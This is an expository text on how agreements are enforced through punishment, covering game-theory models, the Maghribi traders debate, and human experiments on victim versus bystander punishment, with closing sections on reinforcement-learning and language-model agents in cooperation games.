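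Expulsion can also hurt those who carry it out. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989) consider groups whose members don't want the group to shrink, which makes the threat of expulsion less believable. They show that ostracism can still promote cooperation, even in a game with a fixed number of rounds, but it can enforce wasteful rules as well as useful ones. In an experiment by Solda and Villeval, exclusion raised cooperation when the group chose how long it lasted and the excluded member returned quickly. Quick readmission also limited retaliation, which is a different reason for leniency than the one Ali and Miller give.

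### Renegotiation

Exclusion for a term that everyone knows in advance can be part of the threat, but a pardon that the parties arrange after a breach undermines it. Once A has cheated, the threat has failed to deter, and carrying it out may hurt everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma with c = 1 and b = 3, grim trigger leaves both parties with 0 forever when they could have 2 per period. Both would gain by agreeing to start again. But if A expects that, it will cheat, because it can take 3 today and return to 2 tomorrow.

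Two parties can get round this with a punishment that the victim prefers to forgiveness. Suppose A breaches the agreement. It must then keep its promise for one period while B withholds, after which both go back to normal. If A refuses, the punishment starts again. B gets 3 during the punishment instead of its usual 2, so it does not want to waive it. A gets −1 for that period, but if δ ≥ 1/3 it accepts this to restore the relationship. The punishment also deters A from cheating if δ ≥ 1/3, the same threshold as under grim trigger.

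A bystander's threat is harder to make proof against renegotiation, because the violator can pay the bystander to stay friendly. Wolitzky describes a model of informal loans by Karlan and colleagues (2009) in which this can happen. Suppose Ann could gain 5 by not repaying Bob. Her relationship with Bob is worth 2 to each of them, and her relationship with Carol is worth 6 to each of them. If Ann expected to lose both relationships, she would repay. But Carol's relationship with Bob is worth only 1. Ann can pay Carol 1 to make up for losing Bob's friendship, lose her own relationship with Bob, and still be 2 better off than if she had repaid.

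Carol's backing therefore adds only 1 to the debt that Bob can enforce, although Ann values Carol at 6. An intermediary can support a promise only up to the value of the weaker of its two relationships. In the lopsided pair, C's hold over A may similarly be of little use to B if C has hardly anything to lose with B. Karlan and colleagues tested the idea in two shantytowns in Lima, measuring the value of relationships by the time people spent together. The weakest link in a chain of acquaintances largely determined how much the chain mattered for borrowing. This supports the model, though time spent together is a rough measure of a relationship's value.

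Jackson, Rodriguez-Barraquer and Tan (2012) asked which networks of people who exchange favours could survive renegotiation and keep one broken relationship from harming uninvolved people. They found that such networks consist of small, tightly knit groups joined together, and that any two people who exchange favours have a friend in common. Most of the relationships they examined in a sample of Indian villages had such a common friend. Their theoretical result depends on assuming that the violator and the victim can never repair their own relationship. According to Wolitzky, renegotiation imposed much weaker limits in later work that dropped this assumption.

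### Specialised enforcers

A group can also give one member the job of punishing. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2018) compares using such an enforcer with a general withdrawal of cooperation. In the simplest version of the model, everyone sees every action. Each producer chooses a contribution x, which lowers the producer's own payoff by x and raises every other member's by f(x). The enforcer contributes nothing, but can give up y to reduce a producer's payoff by g(y). After a breach, the enforcer punishes the violator once and everyone returns to normal. If the enforcer fails to punish, all the producers stop contributing for good.

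With k producers and one enforcer, the largest contribution and punishment that the group can sustain satisfy

x = g(y) and y = δkf(x)/(1 − δ).

In the first equation, the punishment just offsets what a producer saves by not contributing. In the second, the enforcer will sacrifice up to the value of all the future cooperation that would otherwise be lost. If all k + 1 members are producers and rely on grim trigger, the largest contribution satisfies x = δkf(x). The enforcer's incentive has the extra factor 1/(1 − δ) because the enforcer punishes once to keep benefits that arrive in every later period, whereas a producer has to contribute in every period.

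For example, take five impatient members with δ = 0.1, and let f(x) be the square root of x. Without an enforcer, each can be induced to contribute 0.16, and the group's total payoff is 7.2 per period. Suppose one becomes an enforcer who can spend 1 to inflict a loss of 3, the same ratio as the fines in the textbook experiment. The other four then contribute about 1.78 each, and the total rises to 14.2. If spending 1 inflicts a loss of only 1, the four contribute 0.20 each, and the total falls to 6.3 because the slightly higher contributions don't make up for the loss of a producer.

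The enforcer's reward for punishing is the cooperation that follows, so it would be less willing to punish if the producers also withdrew cooperation in response to a breach. When the violator loses at least one unit for each unit the enforcer gives up to punish it, the group does best to leave punishment entirely to the enforcer. If enforcement is less effective than that, it may help if the producers also withdraw some cooperation.

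Enforcers also make accidental collapse less likely. Under contagion, a single slip by a producer can start a collapse, but with an enforcer, a collapse also requires the enforcer to fail to respond. If each failure happens 1% of the time, independently, both happen together once in 10,000 times.

The enforcer answers to the community, which threatens to stop cooperating altogether if the enforcer fails to punish. This threat is easier to coordinate than a boycott of whichever member cheats, because everyone knows whose failure would trigger it. But it is just as vulnerable to renegotiation, since the producers would all be better off giving a negligent enforcer another chance. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that if enforcers can also punish one another, the producers need to withdraw cooperation only temporarily. They also suggest a hierarchy in which higher enforcers discipline lower ones,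 though the community would still have to discipline those at the top.

### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical example of community enforcement is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They relied on agents overseas to sell their goods, and an agent could easily keep some of the money. The economic historian Avner Greif argued in 1993 that the merchants hired agents from within their own community and that all refused to employ an agent who had cheated any of them.

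Greif's explanation of why a merchant would join a boycott avoids much of the free-rider problem. An agent stays honest if he has enough future income to lose. An agent whom nobody else will hire has less to lose, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest. Each merchant therefore prefers an agent with a clean record, even if the merchant doesn't care about the victim. But the merchant needs to know the agent's record and expect other merchants to refuse to hire a cheat. If he expects them to forgive the cheat, he no longer has to pay the cheat more and loses this reason to avoid him.

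In 2012, Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued that the merchants' surviving letters, most of them from a store of documents in Cairo, do not show the kind of collective boycott Greif described, and that the merchants also used courts to settle disputes. Greif replied the same year that they had misread the evidence and that it supported collective enforcement.

The shortage of recorded boycotts is weak evidence against Greif, since an effective threat seldom has to be carried out, but it also leaves him with few cases that show who actually punished. The use of courts is a more serious problem because it could also explain the agents' honesty. The Maghribis may well have had a working system of community enforcement, but the dispute makes them an unreliable basis for concluding that bystanders will punish when no court can act. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that Greif himself argued in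 1994 that the more formal institutions of the rival Genoese proved more efficient as trade expanded.

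## Laboratory experiments on punishment by bystanders

Historical records seldom show who punished a cheat or why. In a laboratory, an experimenter can give a bystander some money, let them watch one stranger wrong another, and see whether they will pay to punish the wrongdoer. Most of these experiments are one-shot, meaning that anonymous people interact once and never learn who the others were. This removes the reasons for punishing in the repeated-game models, because the bystander has no future dealings to protect and nobody will punish them for failing to punish. A bystander who cares only about money should never pay, so if bystanders reliably fine wrongdoers and not others, that suggests they have some other motive.

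The standard design comes from Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), in *Third-party punishment and social norms*, who added a bystander to two familiar games and ran them with students in Zurich. In the first game the wrong is an unfair division of money, and in the second it is cheating in a prisoner's dilemma. (The players in these games haven't promised each other anything, so what the bystander punishes is a breach of a shared norm and not of an agreement.)

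### The standard game

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, received 100 points and could transfer up to 50 of them to a recipient who had none. The bystander had 50 points and could spend any number of them to fine the dictator, who lost 3 points for each point spent. Before learning what the dictator had done, bystanders stated how much they would spend at each possible transfer (the strategy method). The instructions used the term "deduction points" and never mentioned punishment.

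At each transfer below 50, roughly 60% of the 22 bystanders fined the dictator. They spent an average of 14 points on a dictator who gave nothing, which took 42 points from that dictator, and they spent steadily less as the transfer rose, down to almost nothing at an equal split. A dictator who kept everything still ended up with about 58 points, compared with 50 for one who shared equally, so the fines removed most but not all of the gain from being selfish. The fines also seem to have done little for the recipients, who got 24.5 points on average, not much more than recipients typically get when nobody can punish.

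In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players had 10 points and could keep them or hand them to the other, in which case the experimenters tripled them. Handing over the points corresponds to keeping a promise in the earlier two-party model, with c = 10 and b = 30. If both players handed over their points, each ended with 30, and if neither did, each ended with 10. A player who kept the points while the other handed them over ended with 40. Cheating therefore gained a player 10 points whatever the other did. The bystander had 40 points to spend, and each point spent again took 3 away from a player.

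Eleven of the 24 bystanders (46%) fined a player who had cheated a cooperator. Across all 24, the average spent on these fines was 3.35 points, which took about 10 points from the cheat, almost exactly the gain from cheating. After allowing for the few small fines on cooperators, cheating earned about 0.2 points more than cooperating on average. But a cautious player might still have cooperated, because a cheat watched by one bystander had a slightly better than even chance of losing nothing and otherwise lost about 22 points on average.

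When both players cheated, only five of the 24 bystanders fined them, and the average loss was less than 2 points. Bystanders evidently thought cheating was less serious when the other side was cheating too. This makes sense as a judgement of blame, but it makes bystanders a weak defence once cheating is common.

### Victims compared with bystanders

Fehr and Fischbacher then had the same people make decisions as victims and as bystanders. In one condition, players could fine their own partner in the prisoner's dilemma, while in the other they could fine only a player in a different pair, whose conduct had not affected them. Nobody could punish the partner of someone who was punishing theirs, which ruled out trading favours. The condition people played first influenced what they did in the second, so the results below come only from each person's first condition.

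| | Victims | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Share who fined a cheat | 67% | 59% |
| Average spent, including those who spent nothing | 8.4 | 3.1 |
| Average spent by those who imposed a fine | 12.6 | 5.3 |
| Average loss to the cheat | 25.2 | 9.3 |
| Gain from cheating before fines | 10 | 10 |

(The bystanders' figures are for a player who cheated a cooperator. The victims' figures include six people out of 48 who had cheated too; the other 42 spent 9.2 on average.)

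Bystanders were nearly as likely as victims to impose a fine, but those who did spent less than half as much. Players lost about 13 points on balance by cheating when their victim could fine them, once the small fines on cooperators are included, but gained about 2.4 when a bystander could.

Victims also punished more heavily than bystanders in the dictator game. For every 10 points by which a transfer fell short of an equal split, fines reduced the dictator's earnings by 13.6 points when the victim punished and by 6.2 when a bystander did. A dictator whose victim could punish therefore earned the most by splitting equally. When only a bystander could punish, the dictator earned the most by giving 10 points. The most common transfer was 50 with victim punishment and zero with bystander punishment, although the average transfers did not differ significantly.

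In these experiments, then, injured parties punished enough to enforce the norm, but a single bystander did not. Fehr and Fischbacher infer that enforcing a norm takes more than one bystander, and they expect that more than one is often present in real life. Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement*, also found that bystanders punish less than victims, and they note that having only one bystander could explain the shortfall. In the prisoner's dilemma, two bystanders would have been enough if each had spent as much on punishment as one did alone. But each might have left the punishing to the other, and games with one bystander cannot show this second-order free riding. Bystanders who do not coordinate could also punish too much in total. Kamei (2018) examines this possibility in *Group Size Effect and Over-Punishment in the Case of Third Party Enforcement*.

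The victims' success also depended on cheap punishment. *Enforcement of Fairness Norms by Punishment* describes the usual rate, at which 1 point spent takes away 3, as quite strong compared with punishments outside the laboratory. It adds conditions in which the punisher pays as much as the violator loses, or twice as much. If Fehr and Fischbacher's subjects had spent the same amounts at other rates, victims would have made cheating unprofitable as long as each point took away at least 1.3. A lone bystander would have needed each point to take away 4. At one for one, neither would have deterred a cheat who cared only about money.

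Fehr and Fischbacher also gave victims additional points after they were wronged, so that even a recipient who got nothing could afford to punish. The experiment therefore leaves out the difficulty Antigua complained of, that it had no affordable way to hurt the United States.

### Fifteen societies

Results from students in one Swiss city may not hold for people in general. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) reports experiments with 1,762 adults in 15 populations on five continents, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, villagers in Fiji and wage workers in Accra. The stake in each game was a day's local wage. In the bystander game, the dictator divided the stake, and the experimenters gave the bystander a separate sum equal to half the stake. The bystander could give up a fifth of that sum to take 30% of the stake from the dictator.

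In every population, more bystanders were willing to punish as the division became less equal. Overall, two thirds would punish a dictator who gave nothing. The share was about 28% among the Hadza and the Tsimane of Bolivia, and over 90% among the Gusii and the Maragoli of Kenya. Population accounted for 38% of the variation in the smallest transfer a person would leave unpunished, while age, sex, education, household size, income and wealth together accounted for only 11%. Henrich and colleagues take this as consistent with models in which groups settle on different cultural equilibria. If so, the willingness to punish on a stranger's behalf is partly a local convention, and people drafting an agreement cannot assume that all its members share it.

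Populations whose bystanders punished more also gave more to strangers in a dictator game where nobody could punish. That fits the idea that punishment and generosity develop together, though a correlation across so few populations could have other explanations.

These percentages measure willingness to punish, but the fine was too small to make selfishness unprofitable. Even if every bystander punished, a dictator who kept all of a $100 stake would still have $70 after the fine, more than the $50 left by an equal split.

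The experiments don't allow a fair comparison between bystanders and victims either. Victims could punish in a separate game by rejecting the division, which left both players with nothing. Overall, 56.5% of them rejected an offer of 10% of the stake. Rejecting it cost the victim 10% of the stake and the proposer 90%, whereas a bystander who gave up the same 10% could take away only 30%.

### Cheats or rich players?

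Fehr and Fischbacher interpret the fines as enforcement of shared norms. In one version of this view, described by Krasnow (2016), bystanders intervene against people who break society's rules regardless of what the breach suggests about how they themselves will be treated. But in these games the cheat is usually the richest player. In the first prisoner's dilemma, where the two players got extra points before the fines, a successful cheat had 55 points, the bystander 40 and the victim 15. A bystander who resented anyone with more money would have fined the same person as one who cared about the rule.

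To separate such motives, Leibbrandt and López-Pérez (2012) had the same people decide as both victims and bystanders in *An exploration of third and second party punishment in ten simple games*. A simple model with two types of people, the selfish and those who dislike inequality, best explained the punishment in both roles. Many bystanders did not punish impartially, even though nobody had harmed them. An earlier version of the work, *The Envious Punisher* (Leibbrandt and López-Pérez, 2008), reported that victims and bystanders punished richer players who had chosen the division that was best for the group, and even punished richer players who had made no choice.

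A fine deters cheating only if honest players can avoid it. If a rich player expects to lose 10 points whether or not they cheat, the fine gives them no reason to be honest. A large economy that expected other members to find fault with it whatever it did would be in the same position.

But inequality cannot explain all of Fehr and Fischbacher's results. When both players cheated, each had 25 points, fewer than the bystander's 40, yet a fifth of bystanders paid to fine them. When both cooperated, each had 45, slightly more than the bystander, and only one bystander in 24 imposed a fine. In the later dictator game, the amount bystanders had received from their own dictator did not significantly affect how severely they fined another dictator.

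Bystanders may have several motives at once. *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors* applies a model of mixed motives to Fehr and Fischbacher's comparison and uses simulations to reproduce the gap in punishment between victims and bystanders. Reproducing a known pattern is a weaker test than predicting a new one, but it shows that we can explain the gap without choosing between resentment and principle.

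### Do the experiments exaggerate bystander punishment?

The review *Morality in the anthropocene* calls the evidence for bystander punishment in economic games robust, though this is open to dispute. It also claims that people are most punitive when they are bystanders, but Fehr and Fischbacher found the opposite when they directly compared bystanders with injured parties.

Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, argue that five features of the standard game could inflate the amount of punishment:

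- The bystander has nothing to do except punish or abstain, so every careless or confused choice adds to the total.
- The other players see the result, so the bystander may be punishing to impress them.
- Under the strategy method, bystanders respond to a series of increasingly unfair divisions, which may suggest that the experimenter expects increasing fines.
- The strategy method also has them respond to events that have not happened yet, and people are poor at predicting how angry they will be.
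- People who report anger tend to report envy as well, so studies that don't separate the two may mistake one for the other.

Pedersen and colleagues designed an experiment without these features. Their 315 subjects, students at the University of Miami, believed they were playing with two other people but were playing against a computer program. All three players started with $5. The program, in the role of dictator, took either $4 or nothing from one of the others, and the subject was either the player it took from or a witness.

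In the second round everyone had a new $5. The subject could give the former dictator money, do nothing, or take money away at a cost of 25 cents per dollar removed. The third player was absent and would not see the result. Removing money was cheaper than in the standard game, and subjects were responding to something they thought had really happened.

| After the dictator took $4 | Victims | Witnesses |
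|---|---|---|
| Number of subjects | 61 | 65 |
| Paid to take any money away | 21 (34%) | 11 (17%) |
| Took away $4 or more | 13 (21%) | 2 (3%) |

Victims punished significantly more than witnesses, and the typical punishment by witnesses did not differ significantly from zero. After the researchers adjusted for envy, victims of unfair treatment were angrier than people whom the dictator had treated fairly. Witnesses of unfair treatment were no angrier than witnesses of fair treatment, but they were more envious.

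Two further groups, one recruited online and one made up of students, only imagined the same situation. Among those who imagined being witnesses, 16% of the online group and 6% of the students said they would take away at least $4, compared with 3% of real witnesses. Both groups also predicted more anger than real witnesses reported. This fits the suspicion that people exaggerate their reactions when asked in advance, though the difference in fines was smaller among the students.

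The experiment does not rule out some bystander punishment. Eleven witnesses did pay something, and Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that a much larger sample might have revealed a mild effect. They also removed all the suspect features at once, so their results cannot show which features mattered.

Victims also punished less in Miami, where one third imposed a fine, compared with two thirds in Fehr and Fischbacher's prisoner's dilemma. The reported figures imply that the Miami victims took away less than $1.60 on average from a dictator who had gained $4, so the theft stayed profitable even though punishing was cheap. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but whether victims alone can deter a cheat seems to depend on the design as much as whether bystanders will help.

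Jordan, McAuliffe and Rand (2015) later tested three of the five objections directly, the two about the strategy method and the one about envy, in *The effects of endowment size and strategy method on third party punishment*. They varied how much money bystanders had and whether they decided in advance or in response to an actual choice. Poorer bystanders reported more envy, but neither change had a significant effect on punishment. Bystanders who punished more also reported more anger, but ratings of envy did not predict punishment. Pedersen and colleagues themselves had found that giving witnesses $9 instead of $5 made them less envious without changing how much they punished.

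Envy and the strategy method are therefore unlikely to explain most of the punishment in the standard game. The remaining possible explanations are that bystanders had nothing else to do and that they had an audience. In an experiment by Almenberg and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, bystanders could reward as well as punish, and there was still a small amount of punishment when dictators gave nothing.

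How often bystanders punish thus depends heavily on the setting. About 45% to 65% punish clear wrongs in the standard game, while about 17% did so in Miami. For agreements among states, the lower figure is probably the better guide when bystanders can easily ignore a breach. The higher figures may be closer when a bystander has to take a public position, since being watched, which distorts a laboratory result, is normal in diplomacy.

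### Being watched and being paid

Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier evidence, from a different kind of game, that observers of unfair treatment punish significantly less when they are sure nobody will see what they do. They also cite a study with contrary results.

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, argue that an audience might matter because paying to punish selfishness gives others a reason to trust the punisher. Punishing may be less of a burden for the people who gain most from being trustworthy. In the experiments, a bystander could punish someone's selfishness towards a stranger, and another player then decided how much money to entrust to the bystander. Players entrusted more to bystanders who had punished, and those bystanders returned more of it. When bystanders could also help the victim directly, they punished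 less often, and punishing became a weaker sign of trustworthiness.

A reputation of this kind gives bystanders a selfish reason to punish, which eases the problem of second-order free riding. But bystanders earn trust by being willing to make a sacrifice in public, and the violator may lose little. A government that wanted to look reliable could denounce a breach and impose a token sanction, or send aid to the victim, without making the breach unprofitable.

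Paying bystanders to punish would be a more direct solution, but *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* suggests that it can backfire. In the first experiment, which had 950 participants, dictators chose between keeping $20 and splitting it equally. Some knew that a third player could take $5 or $10 from them whether or not they split the money, and some also knew that this player would earn a bonus for doing so. Making punishment profitable undermined cooperation.

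One likely reason is that a bonus makes it worthwhile for the third player to fine dictators who share, too. If the third player takes $10 only from dictators who keep everything, keeping and sharing both leave the dictator with $10. If the third player takes $10 from every dictator to collect the bonus, a dictator who shares ends up with nothing, while one who keeps everything still has $10.

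## Evidence from repeated groups, everyday life and artificial agents

In most experiments on bystanders, people met once and could not retaliate against whoever fined them. Parties to a treaty deal with each other for years, usually know who has punished them and can retaliate. Some experiments include these features, and field studies record how people respond to wrongdoing in ordinary life.

### Strangers who keep meeting

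Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, put 160 students into groups of four. In every period a computer randomly split each group into two pairs, and each pair played a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, each earned 25 points, and if both defected, each earned 10. If only one defected, the defector earned 30 and the cooperator earned 5. After each period the game had a 95% chance of continuing, so the discount factor was effectively 0.95.

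This is a small version of the rare-meetings example. Cheating gains a player 5 points. The cheat then meets the victim in one period out of three and loses 15 points each time the victim refuses to cooperate, an average of 5 points per period. The victim's refusal alone therefore deters cheating when δ ≥ 1/2, and refusal by all three other members deters it when δ ≥ 1/4. At δ = 0.95, victims could in theory have deterred every breach alone if they could recognise the player who had cheated them.

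| What players could see and do | Average cooperation |
|---|---|
| See only their own match, without names | 59.5% |
| See every action in the group, without names | 58.6% |
| See only their own match, without names, but pay 5 points to take 10 from their partner | 74.2% |
| See every action in the group, with an identity number for each player | 81.5% |

Showing players everything that happened in the group made no difference to cooperation as long as they couldn't tell who had done what. Giving players identity numbers raised cooperation by more than 20 percentage points. Players became roughly 40 percentage points less likely to cooperate with somebody who had cheated them, and they seldom went back to trusting that person. They largely ignored what a partner had done to others, even though they could see the partner's full record, so the increase in cooperation didn't come from the whole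 group turning on known cheats.

Cooperation was therefore highest in groups where victims did most of the punishing. Identity numbers probably helped because they let victims punish the player who had cheated them. Without them, a victim who retaliated by defecting on the next partner punished someone else two times out of three and could spread defection through the group. Concern for reputation may also have played a part. With identity numbers, 87% of players cooperated in the first period of a game, before anyone in the new group had cheated, compared with 73.5% when players saw only their own match. Players may have expected bystanders to care more about their record than bystanders did.

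Four is a very small group, however. In additional sessions with groups of 14 and no identity numbers, cooperation averaged only 23.6%. By the same arithmetic as before, a victim's refusal would still deter cheating in a group that size when δ is at least 0.81. But Camera and Casari did not run the larger groups with identity numbers, so the experiment can't show whether victims would have deterred cheating this way.

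Of the cooperators who met a cheat, 58% spent 5 points on a fine. In theory the fines should have changed nothing, because a selfish player has no reason to punish a partner they won't recognise again. Cheats who had just been fined cooperated in the next period 35% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had escaped a fine. The difference was larger among victims, who cooperated in the next period 76% of the time if they had imposed a fine and 47% if they hadn't.

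The fine seems to have worked mostly by giving victims an alternative to defecting, which kept a quarrel between two players from spreading. People who pay for fines may also be more cooperative to begin with, which would explain part of the gap. But fines were wasteful, as groups with fines achieved 65% of the possible gains from cooperation, compared with 82% for groups with identity numbers, although their cooperation rates did not differ significantly.

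### When the punished can hit back

Players in that experiment could not take revenge on whoever had fined them. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007) made revenge possible in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*. They put 120 students in Rennes into groups of four that stayed together for 20 periods. Each period, the students played the same common-pool game as in the textbook experiment, with 20 units each. They then saw everyone's contribution and could assign punishment points. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings from the contribution stage and also cost the punisher something.

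Most groups then had another round of punishment in the same period, and the versions differed in what members knew when it began. Members who knew who had punished them could retaliate, which economists call counter-punishment. If they knew how the others had punished, they could punish anyone who had not punished a free rider.

| Punishment after the first round | Average contribution, out of 20 |
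|---|---|
| None | 15.5 |
| One round, knowing how others were punished but not who punished oneself | 16.2 |
| One round, knowing everything | 10.6 |
| One round, knowing only who punished oneself | 7.2 |
| Four more rounds, knowing everything | 9.9 |

Counter-punishment reduced contributions by 8.3 units when members could not identify lenient punishers, and by 5.6 when they could. Pressure on lenient punishers raised contributions by 0.7 units when members could not counter-punish and by 3.4 when they could, but neither increase was statistically significant. With only six groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

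The members' later behaviour helps to explain the imbalance. When members knew only who had punished them, those who had punished more than average reduced their punishment in the next period by about half a point for every point of revenge they suffered. When members could see how others had punished, those who had punished too little increased their punishment by only about 0.08 to 0.15 of a point for every point they received. Revenge therefore discouraged the most active enforcers faster than pressure on lenient members recruited new ones. That pressure also had less room to raise contributions, since groups with a single round of punishment were already contributing 15.5 out of 20.

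These results cast doubt on the rule that Mahoney and Sanchirico proposed, under which a group punishes anyone who spares a cheat. People do punish leniency, but too lightly to offset the revenge that enforcers face. An experiment by Cinyabuguma and colleagues, which Denant-Boemont and colleagues summarise, is even less encouraging for the rule. It ruled out revenge, and a second opportunity to punish raised contributions, but apparently because members punished those who had fined generous contributors. Members who had fined free riders also received more punishment than members who had not.

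More rounds of punishment made things worse. In one group, a member who had contributed nothing received 5 punishment points from a member who had contributed 12. The free rider gave 1 point back, received 3 more, gave 2 back and received another 2. In the version with five rounds of punishment, members lost an average of 41% of their earnings from the contribution stage, not counting what they spent on punishing others. They ended up worse off than if nobody had contributed or punished. Some apparently saved their punishment for the last round, when nobody could retaliate.

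One way to limit revenge is to restrict who may punish whom. Andreas Leibbrandt, Abhijit Ramalingam, Lauri Sääksvuori and James Walker tested such restrictions in *Incomplete Punishment Networks in Public Goods Games* (2015). They found that who could punish whom affected contributions more than how much punishment each member could inflict, and that targeted revenge was a major reason people punished generous contributors. An agreement that lets only the injured party punish a breach imposes a similar restriction, but it leaves open whether the violator may retaliate. If so, the injured party faces that retaliation alone.

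### Punishment outside the laboratory

In *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012), the philosopher of economics Francesco Guala accepted that punishment experiments measure a real inclination to punish, but denied that they show how people sustain cooperation outside the laboratory. He found no evidence that the small egalitarian societies anthropologists study enforce cooperation through punishment that leaves the punisher worse off. Historical communities typically solved cooperation problems with institutions that coordinated punishment and reduced the burden on punishers.

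The experimental economist Simon Gächter replied that punishment should be rare wherever the threat of it works. Camera and Casari's results fit this view, since players imposed fines in only 9% of matches while cooperation was almost 15 percentage points higher than without fines. But punishment is also rare where nobody is willing to punish, so its rarity can't settle the argument. A better test is to stage a breach and see how people respond.

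In *Direct and Indirect Punishment among Strangers in the Field* (2014), Loukas Balafoutas, Nikos Nikiforakis and Bettina Rockenbach had people litter in front of strangers. Some strangers confronted the litterer, and some punished indirectly by withholding help. Strangers were less likely to confront a litterer when they could withhold help instead. Other strangers did not reward those who confronted litterers, which counts against the idea that bystanders reliably earn goodwill by punishing in public.

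The same researchers reported in 2016 that people in the field were no more likely to punish a serious violation than a minor one, and that they worried more about retaliation when the violation was serious. But in the laboratory games, bystanders spent more on punishment as the division became less fair. If the field result holds more widely, volunteers may deter small breaches better than large ones.

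*Direct and Indirect Punishment of Norm Violations in Daily Life* (Catherine Molho and colleagues, 2020) covered a wider range of wrongs than littering, which annoys everyone slightly and so has no clear victim. The study followed 257 people, who reported 1,507 violations. People were more likely to confront the offender when they were the victim, when they had more power and when they valued the offender more. They were more likely to gossip when the violation was severe and when they had less power. The study relies on self-reports, but the pattern suggests that people weigh the chance of changing the offender's behaviour against the risk of retaliation.

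### People and governments

None of these punishers was a government. A student pays for a fine out of their own winnings, whereas ministers who raise tariffs pass much of the cost to importers and consumers, who may object. Governments can also negotiate before they retaliate, but the students could not. The students also all had the same power to punish, so these experiments don't test the position of a party like Antigua, which could have hurt its opponent far less than its opponent could have hurt it.

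The 82% cooperation rate therefore does not predict how often states keep their agreements. The experiments are better at showing where people depart from the models. For example, people pay to punish when a selfish player would not, and they ignore a known cheat's record if the cheat has treated them well. Only the record of actual disputes can show whether governments do the same.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

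When the parties to an agreement are software agents, researchers can run experiments on the agents themselves. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) had five agents play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. The agents used reinforcement learning, which means they learned by trial and error which actions brought them the most reward. Each experiment lasted 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated it 20 times. Under direct punishment, each agent decided after every round whether to punish its own partner, while under third-party punishment, randomly selected agents from outside the pair decided.

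An agent that punished another lost 10 units, while its target lost 3. To make up for this, the researchers gave a bonus to any agent that punished a defector. With a bonus of 7, the punisher still lost 3 units, and the agents never learned to punish or cooperate, even when punishing defectors improved an agent's reputation and agents could choose partners by reputation. With a bonus of 12, the punisher gained 2 units, and cooperation emerged under both direct and third-party punishment.

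Profitable punishment had the opposite effect in the human experiment described earlier, where the third player could collect a bonus for fining a dictator who had shared. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents earned the bonus only if the target had defected, which the simulation could check without error. An agreement that rewarded its enforcers would need an equally reliable way to tell who was in breach.

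Third-party punishment led to somewhat more cooperation, but direct punishment produced a higher total reward. The difference came from when the agents learned to punish accurately. Under direct punishment, they began by punishing cooperators as well as defectors, which gave nobody a reason to cooperate. But because there were so many defectors, the agents had many chances to learn that punishing increased their reward only when they punished defectors. They began to punish more accurately after about 140 episodes, and cooperation rose rapidly at around episode 350. They then punished very little, which saved a lot of reward but left the remaining defectors unpunished.

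At first, agents under third-party punishment were better at punishing defectors rather than cooperators, so cooperation rose sooner. But defectors became scarce before all the agents had learned not to punish cooperators, and these agents continued to punish more often than those under direct punishment. This kept up the pressure to cooperate, but each punishment of a cooperator destroyed 13 units. When agents could use both kinds of punishment, cooperation was highest but total reward was lowest, because every interaction gave them two opportunities to punish a cooperator.

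Agents under third-party punishment, unlike those under direct punishment, could see reputations when deciding whether to cooperate, because the researchers gave each version the information that suited it best. Some of the difference in cooperation may therefore come from this information rather than from who did the punishing.

### Language-model agents

Agents that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, don't have to learn a game from scratch. They were trained on a great deal of text about punishment and cooperation, but this doesn't make them behave like people. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents at a time played a common-pool game for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent could join a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend 1 token to give another member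 1 token or to take 3 away.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% (final periods) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama's agents contributed as much as people but hardly ever punished anyone, and rewarded each other instead. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as o1-mini, generally contributed less, and 69% of o1-mini's contributions were a quarter or less of what it had. All these models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems. Llama's results do show that agents can cooperate with almost no punishment, at least when every member of the group runs on the same model. They don't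 show whether such a group could withstand a member determined to cheat.

More recent work also finds that punishment does little to raise contributions among such agents. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raised human contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens but lowered those of language-model agents by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model. The punishment an agent received in one round was barely related to the punishment it gave in the next, so these agents lacked the habit of revenge that did so much damage in Rennes.

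Agents may also be reluctant to write punishment into their own rules. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules that agents agreed on through discussion with rules that an outside optimisation program developed for them. In the common-pool game, one set of agents agreed on a minimum contribution of 1% of each player's wealth. The program produced an instruction to spend a token on punishing anyone who contributed less than 10 in the previous round. The paper's explanation for the difference is that the agents would be subject to the sanctions and the program would not. However, language models may avoid harsh rules for other reasons, such as their training to be agreeable.

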